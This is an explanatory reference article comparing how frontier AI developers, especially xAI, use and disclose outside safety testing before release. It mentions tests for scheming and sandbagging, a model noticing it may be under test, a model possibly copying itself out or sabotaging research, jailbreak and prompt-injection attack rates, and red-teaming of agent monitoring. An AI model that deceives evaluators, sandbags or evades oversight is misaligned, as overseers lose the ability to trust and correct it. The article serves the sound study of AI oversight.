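# Frontier AI developers that do little or no external testing before release

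## What is external pre-deployment testing, and what counts as declining it?

External pre-deployment testing is safety testing of an AI model by people outside the company that developed it, before the public can use the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Mistral and a few others. External evaluators may work for a government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for a nonprofit such as METR, for a company such as the security firm Irregular, or for a university. Ten governments and blocs, including Kenya and the European Union, work on shared testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), but China is not a member.

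External evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a company network without help, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who supervise the model. They also attack the model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, gives three reasons for using external evaluators: to confirm the developer's own results, to try independent methods, and to supply expertise. Evaluators who rerun a borderline result can show that the developer was wrong. Those who design a biology test because the developer is short of biologists are closer to extra staff, and the Forum concedes that this kind of work is less about evaluating safety claims.

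### How a test runs

External pre-deployment testing starts with the developer and the evaluator signing a non-disclosure agreement and settling what the evaluator will test and for how long. The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model, usually through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send prompts to the model while it stays on the developer's servers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical form of outside testing to date. The evaluator often tests a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training. It sends its findings to the developer, which decides what to fix, what to publish and whether to release the model.

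The external testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (2026) is well documented in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a report card on nine developers that draws partly on a questionnaire they fill in. OpenAI gave evaluators early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. Apollo Research tested for scheming and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests. SecureBio and CAISI covered biology, and Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI covered hacking. UK AISI also saw prototype safeguards and unpublished material on how OpenAI's monitoring works, which made weak points easier to find. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its model card (which it calls a "system card"), the developer's own document on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It also makes the release decision, and describes outside results as additional evidence alongside its own.

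"Pre-deployment" testing can finish after a developer has deployed the model internally. The outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished before its public release but after OpenAI had rolled it out widely to its own staff. Meta reported the opposite order for its Muse Spark model. The model released to the public may also differ from the one tested. Google DeepMind told the Institute of "very minor fine-tuning changes" between the version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that the Institute tested and the one Google DeepMind released.

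### Levels of access

An evaluator's access to a model affects what a test can find. The Future of Life Institute asks developers to say where the deepest access they gave falls on a scale. The lowest level is the ordinary public interface with its filters on. At that level, when the model fails to produce a dangerous answer, the evaluator has trouble telling whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer.

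At the next level, the developer switches off the filters, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Google DeepMind reported this level for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, so the level above that uses a helpful-only model, a version without this training. Testing this version gives a much better idea of what the model could do for someone who had bypassed every safeguard. OpenAI and Meta both reported giving evaluators a helpful-only model.

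At two higher levels of access, an evaluator can fine-tune the model (train it further on data the evaluator chooses) or work directly with its weights, the numbers that training produces, and its activations, the internal states it produces while computing an answer. No developer reported either level in the summer 2026 survey. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such methods can uncover dangerous abilities that prompting misses, since prompting cannot cover everything a user might type. Deeper access also creates a security risk. Even log-probabilities, the scores behind the model's choice of each next word, can let an outsider work out the model's size and parts of its design. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the model on their own servers and offering the deeper tools through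 an API.

Many writers sort access into "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box", but these labels do not match the ladder exactly. In the access taxonomy, Charnock and colleagues put a helpful-only model under black-box access, because the evaluator still sees only prompts and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts a helpful-only model in a separate category, "outside-the-box", along with source code and training data. So a developer that reports "black-box access" may have given evaluators the public interface or something much more revealing, such as a helpful-only model.

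Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so every evaluator gets the highest level of access on release day. That access is very useful for later research, but it comes too late to inform the developer's decision to release the model, which cannot be undone.

### Time, quotas and the right to publish

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the longest continuous access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported was between two and three weeks. In that time, an evaluator can run its existing tests and catch obvious faults, but it usually cannot build new tests or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. Some testers have had longer access.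 Before GPT-4o's release, more than 100 outside red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) had access to successive versions for several months, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

Query limits matter because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so an evaluator needs many runs to measure a rare behaviour. A tight quota can leave too few runs to draw any conclusion. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators had higher quotas than the public, but that these were still capped.

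The developer wants to keep its unreleased product secret, and the evaluator wants to keep its test questions from the developer because they could leak into later training. Google DeepMind said it does not log or retain what evaluators type. OpenAI offers the same on request, where technically feasible.

Developers also differ in what they let evaluators publish. OpenAI lets evaluators publish freely on tests they run on the released model, but it must approve anything from the pre-release period. Anthropic allows publication after review and possible redaction. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind reported only its own summaries of the external tests. OpenAI says that CAISI and UK AISI themselves sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

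A developer's control over the assessment affects how "external" the testing is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto a bad result. Payment is common in AI testing too. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators and OpenAI offers to, and both say the money does not depend on the findings. The veto seems a more serious problem than payment, because readers can take payment into account when they judge a report, while a veto can keep them from seeing the report at all.

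### What falls outside the definition

Testing by benchmark partners, outside firms that measure how useful a model is, does not count as external pre-deployment testing. The Frontier Model Forum likewise leaves general performance evaluations out of its account of third-party assessment. The distinction can be hard to see because the same test may be used to show that a model is useful or to assess its risks. Anthropic ran CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and reproduce software vulnerabilities, as part of its cyber risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.7. Z.ai published a CyberGym score of 43.2% for its GLM-5 model, but the Future of Life Institute judged that this had nothing to do with risk assessment. A test counts as a safety test when someone uses it to assess how much harm the ability it measures could do and whether the safeguards would contain that harm.

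Post-release evaluation, meaning outside testing of a model that the public can already use or download, does not count either. Evaluators need nobody's permission and can usually publish what they like. But they have to test hosted models with the public filters in place, and users may have already found whatever they find.

In an embedded assessment, a newer practice, evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe one from March 2026, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. This outside scrutiny went deeper than most, but it tested the company's controls rather than a model awaiting release.

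### The disclosure scale

To compare companies, this reference uses a five-step disclosure scale of its own making. No institute or regulator has adopted it.

| Step | What the public can learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: no report of outside testing |
| 1 | Outside testing took place, by an unnamed evaluator |
| 2 | The evaluator's name, but no findings |
| 3 | Findings, as summarised by the developer |
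| 4 | Findings, in the evaluator's own report |

A release takes the highest step that any of its evaluators reaches, but it stays at step 1 if its evaluators are unnamed. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 index listed nine outside testers, including SecureBio, Apollo Research, CAISI and UK AISI, and noted that METR had published its full report. That report puts GPT-5 at step 4, even though METR did its pre-release work under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. If only OpenAI's summaries had been available, GPT-5 would have been at step 3.

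A high step also does not mean deep testing, because the scale measures what outsiders can check. The same index shows that Google DeepMind gave at least one evaluator of Gemini 2.5 Pro more than three weeks of continuous access, longer than any evaluator had with GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gets a 1 because Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators.

### Silence, absence and refusal

A developer that scores 0 for external testing may have done some without disclosing it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on openness, gives OpenAI a 0 for the instructions it provides to people who write its training data, because OpenAI did not disclose them. That score does not show that these people work without instructions.

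In its summer 2026 entries, the Future of Life Institute distinguishes between finding no public evidence of outside testing and a developer saying it commissioned none. It found "no public mention" of outside testing for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. For GLM-5, it cites Z.ai's own answer that it commissioned none. The Institute printed no questionnaire answers from the other three companies, so some of the difference between them and Z.ai may be due to who answered the questionnaire.

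A developer that answers "no" may still have had some outside testing, because the question covers only tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies by organisations with no financial or governance ties to the developer. A company that paid a contractor to attack its filters, for example, could answer "no" in good faith. Developers' answers also change. In July 2025 Z.ai, then called Zhipu, told the Future of Life Institute that it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them. Later that year it named a Chinese government-linked academy, which had looked at "general safety issues".

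A list of the organizations a developer names can also overstate how much external testing took place. In its 2026 answer about outside testing of GPT-5.5, OpenAI mentioned METR but explained that METR had early access and chose not to evaluate the model directly, because it lacked capacity and the two were already working on a longer assessment.

That case also shows that the developer is not always the party that declines. In the strict sense, a developer declines when it refuses an evaluator's request for access, but these requests are private and outsiders rarely hear of them. A developer that never approaches an evaluator has not refused anyone, though the public is no better protected than if it had. A developer that commissions tests but does not disclose them has declined only to report. Some developers may look for an evaluator and fail to find one. The Frontier Model Forum says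 few organisations can do this work, and the EU code makes an exception for developers that cannot secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

Apart from such legal rules, a developer that skips external testing seldom breaks a promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Where the leading frameworks mention outside evaluation, they include only qualified commitments. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to it "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

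A developer's silence about outside testing is still some evidence that none took place, because a developer that paid for a flattering outside test has good reason to mention it. The silence is stronger evidence when the company publishes long model cards and reported outside tests of its previous model than when it publishes hardly anything about safety.

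## Which developers let outsiders test before release, and which do not?

By 3 June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had each named outside evaluators of their leading model. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had reported no outside testing of theirs, and Z.ai said it had commissioned none. This comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Few people keep such comparisons up to date. Zach Stein-Perlman last updated his two similar trackers in September 2025.

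The table lists the flagship model the Institute examined at each company. The last two columns give that model's step on the disclosure scale and the step of the company's model in the Institute's late-2025 edition.

| Developer and model | Outside evaluators named | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access | Publication terms | Step, mid-2026 | Step, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
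| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Helpful-only model | 2 to 3 weeks | OpenAI must approve anything on the pre-release period | 3 or 4 | 4 (GPT-5) |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Pre-release checkpoints with visible reasoning; level not stated | Not stated | Evaluator may publish after Anthropic's review | 3 | 3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
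| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters off | 2 to 3 weeks | Google DeepMind publishes its own summary | 3 | 1, later 3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Helpful-only model | Not stated | Not stated | 3 | 0 (Llama 4) |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0 | 1 (Grok 4) |
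| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None; says it commissioned no testing | – | – | – | 0 | 2 (GLM-4.6) |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | – | – | – | 0 | 0 (R1) |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | – | – | – | 0 | 0 (Qwen3-Max) |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | – | – | – | 0 | Not covered |

GPT-5.5 gets "3 or 4" because OpenAI told the Institute that UK AISI and SecureBio had published some of their own pre-release work, but OpenAI did not say which models that work covered.

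OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since June. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Claude Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. That puts those models at step 3 or higher.

### The four developers that name their evaluators

Anthropic has the highest overall grade in the index, but it named only one outside evaluator for Claude Opus 4.7, UK AISI. Outside testing is one of 37 indicators, so a company can lead the ranking with little of it. UK AISI examined the model in some depth. It had Claude Opus 4.7 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human more than ten hours, and the model completed about five hours' worth of that work. UK AISI also audited an unreleased checkpoint for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not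 intend, with access to the model's full reasoning. Anthropic named no outside evaluator for biological or chemical weapons. It reported only its own tests there, though eleven expert red teamers took part and the firm Dyno Therapeutics partnered on some of the tasks.

Meta's list of eight organisations is the longest, but some of them seem to have advised Meta more than they tested its model. Scale AI measured how well Muse Spark resists harmful requests, and Handshake AI checked how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Irregular tested the model's hacking ability. Apollo Research looked for deception and for signs that the model can tell when it is being tested. Meta lists Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design together for biosecurity work that included threat modelling, experimental design and help interpreting results, much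 of which is closer to advising Meta than to checking its claims.

For this edition, the Institute asked developers to describe each evaluator's financial, governance and commercial ties to them. OpenAI named seven evaluators of GPT-5.5 but listed only two, the government institutes CAISI and UK AISI, as free of all three kinds of ties. It listed Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio as free only of governance ties, which suggests that OpenAI pays them or is an important customer. Google DeepMind said it checks each evaluator's independence before hiring it. Anthropic and Meta gave no details.

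A few outside evaluators test models for several developers. Apollo Research tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and in 2025 it tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Irregular and SecureBio each worked for both OpenAI and Meta. An evaluator with access to several companies' models can compare them before release, which no single developer can do. But it depends on the goodwill of a few companies for access, and often for income.

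None of the nine companies reported a more demanding kind of scrutiny, in which outside experts review how the developer tested for dangerous abilities and interpreted the results. An evaluator that runs its own hacking test on GPT-5.5 learns about the model's hacking ability, but not whether OpenAI ran its internal tests properly.

### How the index gathers its evidence

The Institute works from public documents, such as model cards, research papers, company policies and press reports, and from a 35-question survey it emailed to the companies on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the survey for the previous edition. The Institute says it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

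The ratings depend heavily on whether a company answered the survey. The two editions contain 17 entries on outside testing, one for each company and model. Nine of the ten entries for companies that answered reach at least step 1, while all seven for companies that did not answer are at step 0.

One explanation is that companies with outside tests to report are more willing to answer a survey about them. Another is that companies disclose testing in the survey that they would otherwise have left unreported. Both probably contribute, and there is direct evidence for the second. In the late-2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute cited only survey answers for the outside testing of xAI's Grok 4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Without the survey, both models would have been at step 0, like Meta's Llama 4. The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic depend much less on the survey, because their model cards describe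 the outside tests and name the evaluators.

A zero for a company that did not answer is therefore weak evidence that no testing took place. Z.ai's zero is stronger evidence because the company answered "no", but it did not say which model it meant, and the 2026 edition's questionnaire still lists the previous edition's models, including GLM-4.6. The Institute took the answer to refer to GLM-5. That is probably right, since Z.ai had reported outside testing of GLM-4.6 only a few months earlier.

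Some companies that responded left questions blank. Anthropic did not say how deep its evaluators' access was on the Institute's scale or how long it lasted, and Meta did not say how long its evaluators had access. Readers could easily mistake these blanks for signs of short or shallow access.

The index also covers only one model per company, so a developer could release smaller models with no outside testing and keep its rating. The Institute is a nonprofit with its own views about AI risk, and one of the index's indicators rewards companies that endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it is safe. This is a good reason to rely more on the facts in the index's entries than on its letter grades.

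Companies may find it harder to stay silent about outside testing in future. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require large developers to state, when they release a frontier model, how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that had no outside testing would have to say so, though the laws would not require it to commission any.

### Who moved between the two editions

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November 2025, five of the eight companies covered had reported some outside testing. By June 2026, the count was four of nine. Meta had joined the companies reporting outside testing, and xAI and Z.ai were no longer among them.

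Meta rose the furthest, from no mention of outside testing for Llama 4 to eight named organisations for Muse Spark. It ignored the survey in 2025 and answered it in 2026. Better reporting could therefore account for some of the rise, but probably not all of it, because Meta also published a long safety report on Muse Spark that summarises Apollo Research's findings.

xAI's fall is harder to interpret. In 2025 it told the Institute that outsiders had tested Grok 4 with a helpful-only model for more than five weeks, longer than any other developer reported, but it did not name them. Its model card for Grok 4.1 does not specify any outside testing. Since xAI also skipped the 2026 survey, the Institute lost its only source of information on the subject. xAI may have stopped commissioning tests, or it may only have stopped reporting them.

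According to its own survey answers, Z.ai went from having a named evaluator to having none. Those answers are better evidence of a real change than xAI's silence, although Z.ai gave no reason for the change.

Google DeepMind's apparent rise is mostly due to where it named its outside testers. It did not name them in its technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in its answer to the 2025 survey it said it had worked with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, the same three it later named for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting that answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro moves from step 1 to step 3, and the only clear change between the two models is that the longest access given to testers was shorter for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

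The two companies with the most established testing programmes both named fewer evaluators than before. OpenAI went from nine for GPT-5 to seven for GPT-5.5, losing METR and Microsoft's AI Red Team. Anthropic went from two to one, because Apollo Research is not among the named evaluators of Claude Opus 4.7. A drop of one or two could have many causes, including an evaluator being busy, as METR was. Still, the gap between these companies and Meta narrowed both because Meta named more evaluators and because they named fewer.

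### Lapses at companies that usually test

Google DeepMind has an external testing programme, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before outside evaluators had finished testing it. The company told the Future of Life Institute that the evaluators had delivered interim findings before the launch, then continued testing and delivered further findings afterwards. Some of the access time Google reported may also have come after the launch, too late to affect the decision to release the model. Beside Google's answer, the index links to a TIME story reporting that 60 UK lawmakers had accused Google of breaking an AI safety pledge.

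Google had another lapse with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It acknowledged in the 2026 survey that its model card summary did not mention the small changes it had made after the final safety tests. The Institute wrongly recorded in its grading sheet that Google had described all the changes in its documentation, probably because Google ticked that option and then explained in the text box that the card had left them out. In its defence, Google said that its longer safety reports give more detail and that it regards Gemini 3 Pro as its last new flagship under its safety framework. The changes may well have been harmless, but a reader of the model card would have assumed that Google had tested exactly the model it released.

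OpenAI rolled out GPT-5 widely to its own staff before the outside tests finished, and later did the same with GPT-5.5. Yet it told the Future of Life Institute that once a model is very good at hacking, even using it inside the company is a risk, because the model could plausibly copy itself out of the company or sabotage research if it were inclined to. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached that level of hacking ability, so by its own reasoning, some of the risk began before the outside evaluators had finished. OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with an automated system that reads their full reasoning, which reduces the risk but doesn't replace an outside test.

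Human uplift trials, the most realistic kind of test, have also become rarer. In these trials, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Panoplia, an outside laboratory, ran one in which novices did real laboratory work, with models that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic reported trials for Claude Opus 4.6. The 2026 index found none for any of the nine flagship models it covered, and no mention of one from OpenAI since GPT-5's model card. A company can therefore keep its place on the disclosure scale while its tests become less informative.

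Outsiders know about several of these lapses only because Google and OpenAI described them in a survey. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the survey and may have had similar or worse lapses.

### The government channel

Developers can also let the US government test their models. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. It said that developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, that evaluators from other agencies may take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with CAISI since 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, both companies renegotiated their agreements to match the priorities of the Trump administration's AI Action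 Plan. Microsoft, which the index does not cover, announced a similar agreement with UK AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

An agreement lets CAISI test a developer's models, but it doesn't show that CAISI tested any particular one. Anthropic has had an agreement for about two years, yet the only government evaluator it named for Claude Opus 4.7 was UK AISI. Transformer notes that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. CAISI may have tested those models and found nothing, or the developers may have left out its results. xAI's new agreement is also no evidence that CAISI tested Grok 4.1, which came out in late 2025. CAISI said it had done more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remain unreleased, but its announcement did not list them.

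Tom's Hardware overlooked Meta when it wrote that every major US frontier developer now took part. In June, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a New York Times report that Meta was the only major US developer still holding out and that the administration was pressing it to submit its models. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) covered the same push, and the quotation in its title suggests that an agreement was close. Whether Meta has signed since then is unconfirmed.

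Meta stayed out of the government's programme but named eight private organisations that had worked on Muse Spark. xAI joined the programme after releasing a model with no reported outside testing. Because Meta had worked with those organisations, a general refusal to let outsiders see its models probably doesn't explain its absence from the programme. It may object to government testing in particular, or it may have been slow to agree terms.

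Government testing became much less transparent soon after the May announcement. According to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, White House officials had CAISI take the announcement down while they completed an executive order. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models internally. OpenAI was among the companies that spoke to the administration about preserving CAISI's power.

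On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later reported that the framework was still unpublished. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers, what developers agree to when they join, or whether they have kept to those terms.

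By November the centre had its third name since 2023, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's Commerce Department officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the same story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

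These changes matter for the disclosure scale because step 4 requires a report by the evaluator itself. As long as the US centre publishes nothing, the public can learn its results only if developers choose to include them in their model cards. A model that only the US centre has tested can reach step 3 at most, and it stays at step 0 if the developer doesn't mention the test.

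## What has xAI let outsiders test before each Grok release?

xAI has reported outside safety testing for Grok 4, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6, and none for Grok 4.1 or Grok 4.5. It has never named the outsiders who looked for dangerous abilities. The company's zero for mid-2026 rests on Grok 4.1, the model that the Future of Life Institute examined, but xAI had a newer one by then. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, eight weeks before the index's cut-off, and it describes outside testing. So xAI did not give up outside testing after Grok 4, and a rating based on Grok 4.20 would have put it at step 1 of the disclosure scale.

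SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and in May Elon Musk said that xAI would stop being a separate company and become SpaceXAI, according to CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*. The new name appears on the model cards from Grok 4.5 onwards.

| Model | Public release | Model card | Outside safety testing reported | Evaluators | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Hacking ability | Unnamed | 1 |
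| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None | – | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17 February 2026 (beta) | 7 April 2026 | Refusals; deception and scheming | Unnamed | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | None | – | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | Hacking ability; refusal of radiological and nuclear requests | Unnamed for hacking; Scale AI for refusals | 1 or 3 |
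| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | None found | – | – | Not rated |
| Grok 4.8 | Unreleased on 10 November 2026 | – | – | – | – |

The table leaves out Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.3. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* lists that model as available in preview from 27 May 2026.

### Grok 4 and the dispute of July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described such a card as standard in the industry. Researchers at rival developers criticised xAI publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless" because xAI had not documented any safety testing. Both worked for competitors, but anyone could check their main complaint by looking for a card.

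Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. His reply answered the charge that xAI had done no such tests, but not the complaint that it had published nothing about them.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published six weeks after the release, partly supports Hendrycks. It reports results from several tests for dangerous abilities, but xAI wrote that these results describe the versions its customers were using at the time of the card, so they don't show what xAI had measured by 9 July. Most of the tests are public benchmarks that outsiders wrote but xAI ran itself, which doesn't count as outside testing. Hendrycks co-wrote at least two of them, the Virology Capabilities Test and MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure.

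In the card's only sentence on testing by outsiders, xAI says third-party testing showed that Grok 4 was still worse than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack. xAI did not name the tester or give a date, method or score. The card mentions UK AISI only because xAI used its free software to run a set of 40 hacking challenges, of which Grok 4 solved 43%.

xAI's decision about hacking safeguards depended heavily on that one sentence. The company added special filters against biological and chemical weapons, but decided that the model's ordinary refusals were enough for hacking, because current models were much weaker than human professionals at carrying out complete attacks. Outside testing was the only direct evidence xAI gave for this comparison. Readers can't tell whether the testers used easy tasks or had little time, either of which would make that evidence weak.

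xAI named biology, not hacking, as its area of highest concern. Grok 4 scored 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test through the API and 71% in the web version, against 22.1% for human experts. These are scores on written questions about laboratory problems, so they don't show that the model could guide a novice through real laboratory work. An outside biology group could have helped to settle that, but xAI reported no outside biology testing.

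xAI's later survey answer, that outsiders had a helpful-only version of Grok 4 for more than five weeks, doesn't settle whether they had it before the release. There were exactly six weeks between Grok 4's release and its card. Outsiders could have had five weeks with the model after 9 July and still finished before xAI published their conclusion. The card gives no dates that would rule this out, so the case that outsiders tested Grok 4 is fairly good, while the case that they finished before the release is weaker.

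### Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) carries the same date as the release, and it mentions no outside testing. There is one ambiguous phrase. xAI described its testing before release as "largely similar" to what it had done for Grok 4, and that had included outsiders. However, the evidence on hacking is different this time. xAI again concluded that the model was well below human experts, but now it based this on its own run of the 40 hacking challenges, where Grok 4.1 solved 39%. If outsiders had repeated their test, xAI would probably have cited it again.

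The Grok 4.1 card also corrects a mistake in the earlier cards. xAI had built a test of several thousand harmful requests in six languages and reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of them. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI noticed that the earlier runs had used only the English requests. With all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the harmful requests in its reasoning mode and 5% in its faster mode. xAI warned that the new figures are not comparable with the old ones, so they don't show that Grok 4.1 was less safe than Grok 4.

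xAI deserves credit for publishing the error. But the wrong figures had stood for three months, in the only public document on Grok 4's safeguards. An outside evaluator that tried a few harmful requests in Arabic or Russian might have noticed that the scores were too good.

For Grok 4.20, xAI had outsiders red-team the model's refusals across several subjects, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and audit it for deception and scheming. This was broader than the hacking test xAI reported for Grok 4, but the Grok 4.20 card leaves out the testers' conclusion, which the Grok 4 card included. Neither card names the testers.

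xAI gave these evaluators an early version of the model and published its own results for the final one. Someone therefore had to check the final version too, and some of its scores were poor. On AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, xAI reported that Grok 4.20 went along with 30% of requests. Grok 4 and the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 had both scored 14%. On AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the material that a model works with, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2% for Grok 4 and 5% for Grok 4.1. xAI may have changed the test settings between cards, which would account for some of the difference. Without the outsiders' findings, nobody else can tell whether they had seen the same weakness in the early version, or whether it appeared later.

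The missing audit results matter for a similar reason. In xAI's own audit, Grok 4.20 said in 9% of cases that it might be in a test. xAI conceded that the model could also notice this without saying so, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. The outside auditors were looking for scheming and may well have studied the same problem, but xAI did not say whether they agreed with its interpretation.

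The dates are less certain for this release. *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*, an article on a little-known news site, dates the start of the public beta to 17 February 2026, seven weeks before the card. If that is right, the public used this model without a card for longer than it had used Grok 4 without one. The outsiders probably had their early version before the beta began, but xAI did not say so.

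### Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that Musk had promised it for 9 July, but CNA reported that developers could use it immediately through the company's API, its coding tool and the code editor Cursor. The earliest version of its model card found so far is dated 14 July, six days after the launch. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) also reported that the model came without a card, but the article's byline appears to belong to an AI writer, so it adds little to the evidence from the dates.

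SpaceXAI may publish some cards when it needs them for European customers rather than when the model first comes out, but the evidence is thin and could be coincidence. CNA reported that SpaceXAI expected to offer Grok 4.5 in the European Union in mid-July, which is when the model's card appeared. The Grok 4 card, which was also late, mentions customers in the EU.

SpaceXAI's 22-page *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) does not mention any safety testing by outsiders, and neither does the version revised on 20 July. The card credits outside firms only with measuring the model's performance on coding and office work. Since January 2026, California law has required a statement on the role of outside evaluators. Neither version of the card includes one, though SpaceXAI may have published it in another document.

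People outside the AI team used Grok 4.5 before its release. According to PYMNTS, Musk announced in late June that SpaceX and Tesla were trying it in a private beta. Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla, and SpaceX owns the developer, so their staff were not independent. Nothing suggests that they were looking for dangerous abilities.

The card's purpose had also changed. xAI wrote the Grok 4.20 card to assess the model's safety, and the card covers little else. SpaceXAI wrote that the Grok 4.5 card is mainly meant to describe what the model can do and where it is most useful. Its safety chapters come after many pages of coding and office benchmarks.

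The two versions of the Grok 4.5 card also differ on whether the model's safeguards were on during WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. In the first version, SpaceXAI wrote that they were on. In the revision, it wrote that it ran the tests in the chapter that includes WMDP without safeguards unless it stated otherwise. The scores are the same in both versions, 90.9% for biology and 87.3% for chemistry. Such high scores suggest that the second description is right, or that the safeguards don't react to these questions. An outside evaluator with its own access could have determined which in an afternoon.

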